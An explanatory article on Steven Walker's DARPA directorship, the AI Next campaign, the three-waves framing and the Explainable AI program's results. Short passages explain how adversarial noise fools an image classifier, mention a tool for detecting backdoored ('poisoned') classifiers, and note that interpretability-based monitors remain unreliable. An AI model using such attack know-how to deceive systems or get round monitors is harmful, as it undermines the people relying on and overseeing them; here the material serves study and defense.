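# Steven Walker's DARPA directorship, 2017–2020, and the AI Next campaign

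## Walker's career and his priorities as director

Steven H. Walker is an American aerospace engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds high-risk research, from November 2017 to January 2020. In September 2018 he announced AI Next, a campaign of about $2 billion to develop artificial intelligence that could take account of its context and explain its answers. Walker had spent most of his career on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound), not AI. A DARPA director sets priorities and approves funding but seldom invents the programs, so it takes care to work out how much of the agency's AI work was Walker's doing.

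### How DARPA works

The US government created DARPA in 1958, in response to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite the year before. The agency pays companies, universities and other outside groups to do its research. When DARPA (2017) announced Walker's appointment, it had about 210 government employees, some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements, and a budget of $2.89 billion for fiscal 2017. By 2019, the budget had grown to roughly $3.5 billion (Hertz Foundation, *5 Questions for DARPA Director Steve Walker*, 2019).

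Walker called DARPA "a bottom-up place" in May 2019, when he and his deputy answered questions from the Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum of reporters who cover the Pentagon. About half of DARPA's employees are program managers, hired for three to five years, and most of the ideas come through them. The leadership tells them which problems it cares about, and they look for something worth trying in their research communities, then argue for the money.

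At an earlier session of the same forum, Walker explained why the short terms matter (Defense Writers Group, 2018). He said that new people keep asking why the agency does things the way it does. They can also take on riskier projects because they will leave in a few years and will not carry a failure through a 20- or 30-year career. He added that the White House, Congress and the Pentagon give DARPA very little direction and let it start and stop its own programs.

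### From the Air Force to the director's office

Walker earned a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in aerospace engineering at the University of Notre Dame, and a master's in mechanical engineering at the University of Dayton. He started at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where he worked on thrust vectoring (steering an aircraft by redirecting its exhaust) and on ways to predict exhaust noise. He later managed the laboratory's research program in unsteady aerodynamics and hypersonics, and served at the Pentagon as special assistant to the director of defense research and engineering.

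Walker first came to DARPA as a program manager in its Tactical Technology Office, which he later led. There he began Falcon, a $500 million program with the Air Force to develop and flight-test technology for long hypersonic flights and for cheap space launches at short notice. From 2010 to 2012 he was the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, and set the investment strategy for a $2 billion-a-year research program.

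Walker returned to DARPA in August 2012 and became deputy director under Arati Prabhakar that October. He became acting director when Prabhakar left in January 2017, and on November 8, 2017, Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, announced his appointment as the agency's 21st director. Walker seems to have counted his tenure from January, since he said in May 2019 that he had taken over about two and a half years before. That is fair, because he was already running the agency when it launched its 2017 programs.

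### Four priorities

Walker described his four priorities to reporters on March 1, 2018. DARPA would help defend US territory, help deter and defeat "peer competitors", meaning countries like China and Russia, and get better at counterinsurgency and counterterrorism. He called the fourth priority "foundations", which meant seeing where technology was heading and turning it into military capability.

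These priorities are broad enough to cover nearly anything DARPA might fund, so the programs he named under them are more informative. For homeland defense, he talked mostly about biology. He described Safe Genes, an effort to understand gene editing well enough to block or reverse an edit released by accident or on purpose. He also described P3, which aimed to protect a large part of the population from a new infectious disease within 60 days by giving people genetic instructions for making the antibodies themselves. For counterinsurgency, he named information warfare and the Subterranean Challenge, a competition to sense what is inside tunnels, caves and underground city infrastructure without sending people in.

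Space was part of the competition with China and Russia. The Pentagon relied on a few large satellites in geosynchronous orbit, far above the Earth. They were very capable but expensive and slow to build. Walker wanted to add many small satellites in low orbit, based on cheap commercial designs and replaced every two or three years, so that an enemy would do little damage by destroying one. DARPA's program for this was Blackjack, a planned demonstration with 20 satellites.

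In electronics, the concern was China's spending, which Walker put at $150 billion. DARPA responded with the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which funded work on new designs and manufacturing methods, such as three-dimensional chips. Walker expected about $150 million for the initiative in fiscal 2019, on top of about the same amount for existing programs.

Walker did not mention AI in his opening remarks that morning. When a reporter asked in which technologies the United States was falling behind, he said it was not behind in AI, at least not yet, and pointed to biology instead. He did not describe DARPA's AI work at any length until another reporter pressed him. His answer then included the "third wave" of adaptable systems that AI Next would later fund.

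By September 2018, Walker was giving AI more prominence. At DARPA's 60th-anniversary symposium, two days before the agency announced AI Next, he restated the four priorities as "strategic imperatives" and listed the technology races that the country had to win. AI came first, ahead of microelectronics, synthetic biology and neurotechnology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Sets Course for the Future* (2018). In May 2019 he chose to tell reporters about two areas, AI and biotechnology. But when the Hertz Foundation asked him that July which DARPA innovation he was most excited to see develop, he chose genome editing and synthetic biology.

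The order in which a director mentions his priorities is crude evidence of their importance, but here it is consistent with the funding. DARPA put the cost of AI Next at $2 billion and the electronics initiative at $1.5 billion, so AI was the larger of two major investments. AI was also part of his other priorities. Blackjack needed a form of AI to configure its satellites in real time, and by May 2019 about a third of DARPA's 250 programs were developing AI, making it more robust or applying it.

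### The hypersonic forecast

Hypersonics was the field Walker knew best. In spring 2017, as acting director, he had DARPA brief Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work on how the United States compared with its rivals in the field and push for a national initiative. The next budget included more money for hypersonics, but less than DARPA had wanted and none for test facilities. DARPA did most of its hypersonic ground testing at a single site at Langley. Walker said China was building two or three times as many facilities as the United States had.

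DARPA was developing two missiles with the Air Force. In Tactical Boost Glide, a rocket carries an unpowered glider up to speed and releases it. The Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept, or HAWC, is powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. Walker regarded the overlap as deliberate, because the field was difficult and one approach might fail. Both missiles launch from aircraft, which makes repeated tests cheaper than putting each vehicle on a large ballistic rocket. He thought repeated tests were essential because computer models become unreliable at hypersonic speeds and ground facilities cannot reproduce all the conditions of flight.

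In March 2018, Walker told reporters, "We're going to start flying these systems in 2019." In May 2019, he still hoped to fly both by the end of the year. He said the flights might slip into early 2020 but would happen within a year. The teams were in the early stages of assembling and testing the hardware, and they still had to satisfy safety boards and get a slot at a test range.

HAWC took longer. In September 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a successful free flight of a missile built by Raytheon with a Northrop Grumman engine. This was about 21 months after the original date of the end of 2019, and well after Walker had left. The program manager praised the test crews for persevering through the pandemic, but the original date had passed before it reached the United States. A version by Lockheed Martin and Aerojet Rocketdyne flew in spring 2022, and Aerospace America also recorded its first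 flight test. DARPA (2022) reported a second Raytheon flight that July.

The glider's record is harder to follow because DARPA tested it in secret. Steve Trimble's *Design Fix Required After DARPA Secretly Tested Hypersonic TBG* reported that the agency had acknowledged a flight attempt but declined to give details; the headline indicates that the design then needed a fix. His *Hypersonic ARRW Missile Facing Year-Long Delay, GAO Says* reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had found a setback of nearly a year for the glider and expected a similar delay to the Air Force missile that built on it. By May 2022 DARPA was planning a third glider flight, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA maturing scramjet powered hypersonic weapon concept through follow on program* (2022), so two had presumably already taken place.

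Both concepts eventually flew, but later than Walker had predicted, a delay typical of weapons development. He had also helped secure Air Force money for prototypes to follow the glider.

### Griffin above, Highnam below

For most of his tenure, Walker reported to Mike Griffin, a former head of NASA and the first under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a post Congress had created to speed up new technology. The two agreed on hypersonics. Walker said in March 2018 that Griffin had personally told him it would be a top priority, and a year later he credited Griffin with getting much more money for it into the armed services' budgets.

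Griffin got on badly with many other officials. His main dispute affecting DARPA was over the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing equipment and aims to field them within two to five years. Griffin wanted to put the office under Walker. He told C4ISRNET that he and his deputy were reviewing dozens of its projects themselves, and that DARPA already had the staff and review process for the job. The office's $1.4 billion portfolio would have enlarged Walker's responsibilities by about 40 percent.

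The Joint Staff and three military commands objected to the move, according to Breaking Defense's *Top DoD Official Shank Resigns; SCO Moving To DARPA* (2019). They argued that DARPA works on very hard problems with no fixed timetable and no particular user in mind, which is close to the opposite of what the office was for. The office's director, Chris Shank, left in June 2019 after opposing the move. Congress eventually transferred the office from Griffin to the deputy secretary of defense, according to *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head* (Thomas, 2020).

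Walker seems to have stayed out of Griffin's quarrels. *'Smartest guy in the room'* (Bertuca, Doubleday and Sherman, 2019) describes them, drawing on more than a dozen current and former officials, and Walker is not among the people it names. It does report that Griffin had fallen out with Fred Kennedy, head of the Pentagon's new Space Development Agency, over Kennedy's reliance on commercial investment for a low-orbit satellite network. Walker had built Blackjack on much the same idea, so he and Griffin could have disagreed too, but there is no sign of a dispute. Griffin said at a 2019 Hudson Institute event that he expected Walker to continue as director, according to the transcript, *Ensuring U.S. Technological Superiority*.

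For AI, the more important relationship was with Peter Highnam. DARPA (2018) announced his appointment as deputy director that January. Highnam has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He had analyzed seismic data on parallel computers for the oil-services company Schlumberger, managed DARPA programs in electronic warfare and airborne communications, and directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. AI was first among the fields in which DARPA expected him to help.

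Walker announced AI Next and spoke readily about its purpose, but statements about how the campaign worked often came from his deputy, Peter Highnam. When a reporter asked for an update in May 2019, Walker said "I'll let Peter do this one", and Highnam explained the campaign's aims, structure and awards.

### Departure and later posts

Walker announced his resignation on December 17, 2019, effective January 10, 2020. *DARPA head resigns, moving on to industry* (Aitoro, 2019) reported that a spokesman would not name his next employer. DARPA's list of his achievements included AI Next and the electronics initiative, the revival of its hypersonic and space work, a long-range anti-ship missile developed in half the usual time, and a biology program that DARPA said had helped cut Ebola death rates by more than 70 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Walker Stepping Down as DARPA Head* noted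 that several other senior defense officials were leaving that month.

On January 9, the day before Walker's last day at DARPA, Lockheed Martin named him vice president and chief technology officer, starting on January 13. Sandra Erwin reported for SpaceNews that he would oversee the company's internally funded research and act as its link to outside scientists.

Lockheed's work overlapped with Walker's old job. The company was one of the two HAWC contractors. It was also building the Air Force missile that drew on Tactical Boost Glide, according to *Air Force's Hypersonic ARRW Missile Fails First Flight Test* (2021). Reuters' *Lockheed Martin names Steven Walker as chief technology officer* (2020) said that his DARPA work on hypersonic weapons and low-orbit satellites would help the company win contracts, and that Lockheed expected $1 billion in hypersonic sales that year. Neither Reuters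 nor Erwin reported anyone accusing Walker of a conflict of interest, and neither included a response from him or Lockheed on the point. A reader may still be uncomfortable that only a weekend separated the two jobs.

Highnam became acting director and served until September 24, 2020, when DARPA (2020) announced the swearing-in of Victoria Coleman, a computer scientist, as the 22nd director. (The announcement misdates Walker's departure to January 2019.) Highnam was acting director again from January to March 2021 and remained deputy director until October 2022, according to *Peter Highnam*, his official biography from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses).

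Walker has since retired from Lockheed. He works as an independent consultant and sits on the boards of three research and technology organizations, including SRI International, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's biography of him, *Steven Walker*. He also belongs to that board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered its creation in January 2026 by merging two older panels, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). Coleman is also one of its 33 members. The under secretary for research and engineering chooses the topics the board studies, and Highnam now holds a senior post in that under secretary's office.

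## Walker's case for AI that adapts and explains itself

The argument behind AI Next was older than Walker's directorship. It was based on a division of AI into three waves, which the computer scientist John Launchbury began presenting in 2015, while at DARPA. According to Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023), a notice from the software company he founded, he wanted to make sense of a burst of progress in machine learning and show where DARPA's research fitted in. The Living Library's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* names him as director of the agency's Information Innovation Office and the speaker in its video about the waves. Technica Curiosa had published the text of the talk, as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by March of that year, nearly eight months before Walker's appointment.

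### The three waves

In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and the computer applies them. Walker's example was the tax program TurboTax. These systems can reason about a narrow subject, but they cannot learn and they handle uncertainty poorly. In the second wave, engineers train a statistical model on large amounts of data to classify things or make predictions. Walker cited AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go.

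The third wave of AI did not exist yet, but DARPA hoped it would bring systems that understand their surroundings, adjust when those change and explain their answers. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as director, Prabhakar gave the example of a program that labels a photograph as a cat and adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws.

Prabhakar used DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles to show what the second wave had added. In 2004 the vehicles followed their GPS route accurately, but they missed obstacles or reacted to ones that were not there, and none finished the course. Five finished in 2005, and Prabhakar credited a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from the sensor data and picked out the best surface to drive on.

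"First wave" and "second wave" refer to methods, while "third wave" refers mostly to abilities that DARPA wanted. A system that reached those abilities through statistical learning alone, which is possible in principle, would belong to both the second and third waves. For example, DARPA counted its Explainable AI program as third wave, although the program's goal was a set of machine-learning techniques.

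Officials also used the labels loosely. In May 2019 Walker told the Defense Writers Group about a thought-controlled prosthetic arm that lets amputees feel what they touch. He called it an application of "first wave AI". Minutes later, Highnam cited the same work as second wave. He explained that the software learns to translate between nerve signals and the arm's movements and sensors, and needs continuous recalibration. Highnam was right by DARPA's definition, because nobody writes those translations out as rules.

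Highnam also summarized the waves in his own shorthand as describe, recognize and explain. In *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Highnam (2018) dated the first wave to the 1960s through the 1980s and the second from the 1990s onward, and marked the third as "emerging". Walker's slip about the arm did not weaken his argument, but it suggests that he used the waves more to talk about goals than to classify technology.

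### From black boxes to trust

Walker was already arguing that AI should explain itself before he became DARPA's director. As deputy director in 2016, he told an Air Force Association conference that third-wave AI would let machines explain themselves to their users, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smart People and Smart Machines*. In June 2017, as acting director, he said that "a lot of AI today is a black box", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*. He said a neural network takes in data and produces an answer that is right 90 percent of the time, but in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up". The percentages were presumably an illustration, since he didn't tie them to a particular system.

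DARPA was concerned with the kinds of errors AI made as well as their number. In 2016, Prabhakar showed an Atlantic Council audience a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a computer had identified as a baseball bat. She said the best systems could beat people at analyzing images, but "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also reported the remark. C4ISRNET described a military version, in which software analyzing a drone feed mistakes a rake for an AK-47.

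In March 2018 Walker also raised the problem of brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when its inputs differ, even slightly, from its training data. He told the Defense Writers Group that learned systems did a great job of recognizing patterns, probably better than people, but were easy to trick and tended to fail when the data changed. Both weaknesses are worse in war, where a system will meet conditions its designers never saw and an enemy will have reason to deceive it. A good record on past data is therefore little help to a soldier deciding whether to believe a system's answer. Walker concluded that the soldier needed the machine to "tell me how you got to that answer", as he put it in We Are The Mighty's *DARPA researchers see future wars won with hypersonics and artificial intelligence*.

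This argument has a gap, because explanations may help a person catch a mistake but do not make the system less brittle. People also trust many machines that give no explanations. Highnam's own example of trust, in May 2019, was car brakes, which drivers trust because they work.

Walker gave a partial answer at the same session when he said that testing an autonomous system in the usual way would take an almost infinite number of test points. If engineers cannot test a system in all the conditions it will meet, its users need some other way to judge it, and an explanation might be one. Walker did not treat explanation as the only way. In June 2017 he also described a program on verifying learning systems, and Highnam later spoke of systems that could monitor themselves and warn users when conditions no longer matched their training.

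Walker did not want the armed forces to wait for the third wave of AI. DARPA was already applying machine learning where he thought it made sense, such as in electronic warfare and sharing the radio spectrum.

### The panda and the stop sign

At a hearing on March 12, 2019, Highnam used two examples from academic research to show senators what brittleness looks like. The Senate Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

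The first was a row of three images. From left to right, they were a photograph of a panda, a pattern of visual noise, and the photograph with the noise laid over it. A trained classifier had labeled the original photograph correctly. A person would still see a panda in the third image, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon with high certainty.

The attacker calculates the noise in this kind of attack rather than choosing it at random. The classifier's own mathematics shows which way to change each pixel to make the correct label look less likely, and the attacker shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. Each shift is too small for a person to notice, but together they change the result.

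The classifier's certainty matters here as much as its mistake, because a soldier who ignored any low-probability answer to stay safe would still have accepted the label "gibbon."

An attacker needs access to the digital image to alter the panda, but Highnam's other example required only a small sticker on a stop sign. The sign still looked like a stop sign to a person, but a highly trained system classified it as a speed limit sign. Highnam asked the senators to think about autonomous vehicles, and then about enemies, who could use such tricks to take camouflage and deception "to a whole new level".

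Researchers constructed both failures on purpose, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. But they show that a system can recognize ordinary photographs very well without processing them the way people do.

It is less clear that an explanation would have helped, because anyone who looks at the panda can already tell that the label is wrong. Explanations would be more useful to an analyst with too many images to check, but they would not help a driverless car with nobody watching the road. The car needs a more robust classifier, which DARPA was also trying to develop.

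### What the XAI program tested

Explainable AI (XAI) was DARPA's main attempt to build AI that gives its reasons. The agency issued its call for proposals in 2016, under Prabhakar, and the four-year program began in May 2017, when Walker was acting director. He inherited the program but became its best-known advocate.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha defined an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. A list of the system's internal steps would not be enough. They noted that early rule-based AI could already produce such a list, and that users still did not understand it well enough.

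DARPA started from the view that accuracy and explainability pull against each other. Deep neural networks tend to be the most accurate systems and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to follow but less accurate. The agency saw three ways around the problem:

- Researchers could modify a deep network so that it learned features people can understand, or train a second network to describe what the original one was doing.
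- They could use a different kind of model with a clearer structure, such as one that represents causes and effects.
- They could treat the system as a sealed box, vary its inputs, watch its outputs and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Eleven teams worked on these techniques and on ways to present the results to users. A twelfth, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

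DARPA set two kinds of test problem. In data analysis, software searches large amounts of video and images for items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and an analyst decides which to report. The software often raises false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why it flagged each item. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated vehicle on missions, reads its explanation of what it did and decides which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, for example, worked on driving, the strategy game StarCraft II and answering questions about pictures.

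The user studies were the most important part of the design, because DARPA judged an explanation by its effect on people. Researchers planned to compare users who got full, partial or no explanations, along with users of a standard system that could not explain itself. They would measure whether users were satisfied, understood the system, could predict what it would do, did the task better, and trusted it when they should. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. But each team picked its own test problems in the first phase, which must have made it hard to compare techniques.

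### What the user studies found

Matt Turek of DARPA summarized the results for the National Academies in July 2021, after Walker had left. He reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people had taken part in the studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them. The other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, some through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, so most were probably not soldiers or intelligence analysts.

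Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this is weak support for Walker's argument, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. These performance findings are the best evidence for Walker's argument, because he was concerned about the 10 percent of answers that a black box gets wrong.

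Turek also reported that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse. This result is awkward for a technology that Highnam had described to the Senate as a way to build trust in "difficult, stressful situations". A soldier under fire may lack the time that an intelligence analyst might have to study an explanation.

Some of the individual projects did well:

- Berkeley's "guided zoom" checked whether a classifier was looking at the right part of a picture by comparing the evidence for its decision with the evidence it had learned from in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These are small gains, but they show that work on explanation does not always cost accuracy.
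- Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar scans. Radiologists could predict what the algorithm would say better than they could predict the condition itself.
- Carnegie Mellon University developed a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

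In another Berkeley result, users' trust in a self-driving system rose significantly more when they could give it advice as written rules than it did with explanations alone. The advice also made the car safer, so the extra trust had some basis. Walker had asked what a soldier would need to know about a machine, but being able to correct it seems to have mattered more to these users.

### Lethal force, general AI and China

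Walker was comfortable with a good deal of autonomy. In March 2018 he distinguished "autonomy at rest", software that helps people decide faster, from "autonomy in motion", which covers robots and vehicles. He cited the programs that found and repaired flaws in code at DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge as an example of the first, and Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that DARPA had handed to the Navy, as an example of the second.

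Walker said Pentagon policy was clear that a machine would not make the decision to use lethal force, and he agreed with that policy. The 2012 directive then in force was looser than he made it sound. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without saying what those levels were. Walker did not think the policy held back innovation, though he was unsure whether China and Russia had the same one. In May 2019 he still wanted a human to make the lethal decision, but left open whether that person had to be on board the ship or vehicle. He expected warfare to become "highly autonomous" but thought morality and ethics would keep it from ever becoming fully autonomous.

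Walker was calm about the dangers of AI. On December 6, 2018, the columnist David Ignatius interviewed him at the Washington Post's "Transformers: Defense" summit, which DVIDS (2018), the Pentagon's media service, also recorded. *DARPA head on AI dangers* (2018), a blog post, reproduces part of the newspaper's report. In it, Walker called AI "a very fragile capability" and said that general AI was a long way off, even with the third wave. He said its dangers were "not one of those things that keeps me up at night".

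As acting director, Walker told an audience that the thought of a man-made pathogen to which people had no resistance kept him awake, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Robots, exoskeletons, and invisible planes*.

Walker's calm depended on how the Pentagon was using AI at the time. He told Ignatius that he did not see machines there "doing anything by themselves". A fragile system is a small danger if people check everything it does, but the danger grows if they stop checking, which was the reason he gave for wanting explanations.

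Federal News Network reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had been warning for months that China or Russia could overtake the United States in AI. Walker disagreed, saying in March 2018 that he would put US AI work "up against anybody at this point". Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* (2018) presented this as a rebuttal of the technology executives.

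Schmidt was talking about what could happen and Walker about the present, so they were not quite contradicting each other. Walker also said that he did not know exactly what Schmidt had claimed, and that by "not falling behind" he meant that DARPA was investing heavily in the next generation of AI. He made no comparison with Chinese research or spending, and he agreed that a national approach to AI would make sense.

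The evidence for Schmidt's warning was stronger for China than for Russia. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, testified alongside Highnam in 2019 that Chinese local governments had pledged more than $7 billion for AI and that Beijing aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025. He said Russia trailed both China and the United States in investment, research and startups. In his written testimony, Highnam said DARPA was confident because the rest of the world was working mostly on the second wave, while DARPA was also pursuing the third. That would be an advantage only if the third wave required something everyone else was neglecting.

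### The third wave and AI in late 2026

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are second wave by DARPA's definition, because engineers train them statistically on huge amounts of data. Launchbury returned to his three waves in 2023 to help explain these models. But the best models of late 2026 do not fit two earlier descriptions of AI. Prabhakar's slides described second-wave systems as having "no contextual capability and minimal reasoning ability", and Walker said in 2018 that AI systems "fail miserably" at adapting to changes in their environment.

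The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model learns in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

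One reading is that scaled-up machine learning overtook the third wave. Highnam had told the Senate that DARPA was looking past machine learning to what came next, but much of what he hoped to find came from companies extending machine learning itself. DARPA had not ruled this out. Highnam said in May 2019 that "we don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet", and his Senate testimony allowed that machines might learn common sense. But the agency did present adaptation as something beyond the second wave, and that forecast looks wrong.

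The other reading is that reliability and explanation still need other methods. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard one, so its performance still depends a good deal on the setup. A high average score would not have satisfied Walker, since his black box was already right 90 percent of the time. Language models can give reasons in plain English, which would have impressed DARPA in 2017. But those reasons are output from the same network, and a user cannot tell from reading them whether they describe how the model reached its answer.

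Researchers can also try to look inside the network. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

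The first reading fits adaptation better, and the second fits explanation. DARPA had expected adaptation and explanation to arrive together, in systems that would build explanatory models of the world and use them to handle new situations. AI models in 2026 can handle many new situations, but a soldier who wanted to know why one of them gave a particular answer would still have much the same trouble Walker described in 2017.

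## How AI Next was funded and what it produced

Walker announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, in his closing remarks at DARPA's 60th-anniversary symposium in National Harbor, Maryland. He said the campaign aimed to transform computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving" (DARPA, 2018). He also said that training a machine for every eventuality was costly and impossible.

In his 2019 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Highnam traced the campaign's aim to J.C.R. Licklider, an early head of DARPA's computing research, who in 1960 imagined people thinking with a computer as they would with a capable colleague. Walker credited Highnam with leading AI Next, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. He also said DARPA would build on companies' AI work but concentrate on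 problems that were too risky for them or paid too little in the short term.

### How much of the $2 billion was new

DARPA described AI Next as an investment of "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs". In his speech, Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that he said would include all of the agency's AI investments. Both totals included work DARPA was already funding, so neither represented a $2 billion increase in spending.

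Two billion dollars over five years is about $400 million a year, or 14 percent of DARPA's fiscal 2017 budget of $2.89 billion. In a Bloomberg Government analysis, *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence’s ‘Valley of Death’?*, Chris Cornillie pointed out that the Pentagon had already requested $448 million for DARPA's AI research in fiscal 2019. He concluded that AI Next "more or less reflects continuity" and that it was unclear how much new spending there would be.

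Later budget figures allow a rough answer. Inside Defense reported the request for fiscal 2020, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) covers the next three years. The shares in the last column are approximate.

| Fiscal year | DARPA's AI research | Kind of figure | Source | Share of DARPA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $307 million | Invested | Cornillie | 11% |
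| 2019 | $448 million | Requested | Cornillie | 13% |
| 2020 | $409 million | Requested | Inside Defense | 11% |
| 2021 | $412 million | Actual | National Science and Technology Council | – |
| 2022 | $457 million | Enacted | National Science and Technology Council | 12% |
| 2023 | $412 million | Requested | National Science and Technology Council | 10% |

The five years from 2019 to 2023 add up to about $2.14 billion, so DARPA's headline figure was about right. If the agency had kept AI at its 2017 level, it would have spent about $1.54 billion over the same period, so roughly $600 million was new by that measure. Compared with the $448 million in the 2019 request, none of it was new, because five years at that rate would have come to $2.24 billion.

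The second comparison is the better test of the campaign itself. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018), a budget document from February 2018, attributed a planned 2019 funding increase to new programs in AI and human-machine collaboration. Walker was running the agency when it made that request, so he can take some credit for the growth, but the growth was under way seven months before he announced AI Next. Congress also added $25 million for AI in fiscal 2019, according to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019).

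After the announcement, DARPA sometimes got less money for AI than it wanted. It planned to spend $459 million on AI in fiscal 2021, according to the White House's *President Trump’s FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries*, but the actual figure was $47 million lower. AI did not displace the agency's other work. DARPA's total budget was growing, with a request of $3.6 billion for fiscal 2020 according to the American Institute of Physics, and AI's share stayed between 10 and 13 percent.

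All these sums depend on what officials counted as AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, found that estimates of military AI research vary with the definitions and measures used. When the number of federal programs labeled as AI rose sharply in the 2020 budget, Cornillie suggested in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* that agencies might be overstating their AI work to attract funding. DARPA's totals show no obvious sign of this, since they stayed fairly steady after 2019.

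### Three thrusts and five technical areas

Highnam told the Defense Writers Group in May 2019 that under the campaign DARPA would make second-wave AI (machine learning) more robust, apply it aggressively and try to create the third wave. Walker had listed the same three goals in September 2018, but he put the third wave first and said DARPA's AI work would center on it.

DARPA also divided the campaign into five technical areas, which it described most fully in DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, an archived web page:

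- **New capabilities** meant using AI in more of DARPA's projects and in the Pentagon's paperwork. In 2018 the agency suggested that AI could vet a security clearance in a week or approve software for military use in a day. The later page mentions both tasks but neither deadline.
- **Robust AI** was research into how and why AI systems fail, which DARPA admitted was poorly understood.
- **Adversarial AI** dealt with enemies who alter a system's inputs, corrupt its training data or hack its software.
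- **High-performance AI** was about using less power and less data. DARPA had already demonstrated an analog processor that ran AI algorithms 1,000 times faster than the best digital ones, with 1,000 times the power efficiency.
- **Next-generation AI** covered explanation and common sense.

Only the last of these was clearly about the third wave, so Highnam's order probably describes the campaign better than Walker's. Highnam also said bluntly that second-wave AI was not yet ready for use on its own where safety was critical. One response was the Assured Autonomy program. Its researchers added machine learning to conventional control systems so that the systems could handle a wider range of conditions, then built in monitors to guarantee performance within set limits.

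DARPA gave several different counts of its AI programs. In September 2018 it said that more than 20 were advancing AI and more than 60 were applying it, which matches Walker's total of 80 out of 250. Six months later Highnam put the figures at more than 24 and more than 55. *AI Next*, another archived DARPA page, puts the campaign at "some 50 new and existing programs". DARPA does not explain the lower number, which may leave out programs that merely used AI.

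The $2 billion cannot have paid for every project in the larger count. DARPA listed its Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which alone had a budget of $1.5 billion, among the projects applying AI. The National Science and Technology Council also reports DARPA's electronics research separately from its AI research.

Walker said a recent colloquium for DARPA's AI researchers had included a two-hour session on the ethics of AI, led by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. All of the agency's biology programs had an outside panel on ethical and legal questions, and Highnam said DARPA was still working out what the equivalent for AI should be.

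### AI Exploration

DARPA normally takes six to nine months to get from a call for proposals to a signed contract. Under AI Exploration, which it announced in July 2018, the agency posted a topic online, collected proposals, and made awards within about 90 days. It could move this quickly because it used "other transactions", agreements that avoid some of the usual procurement rules. Each award was worth up to $1 million, and the researchers had about 18 months to find out whether their idea was feasible.

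By March 2019 DARPA had done this for six topics and committed about $45 million. With a limit of $1 million each, that means at least 45 awards, or more than seven per topic on average. The topics included automating the discovery and organization of knowledge, building the laws of physics into AI systems, and helping electrodes near a nerve adjust as scar tissue forms around them.

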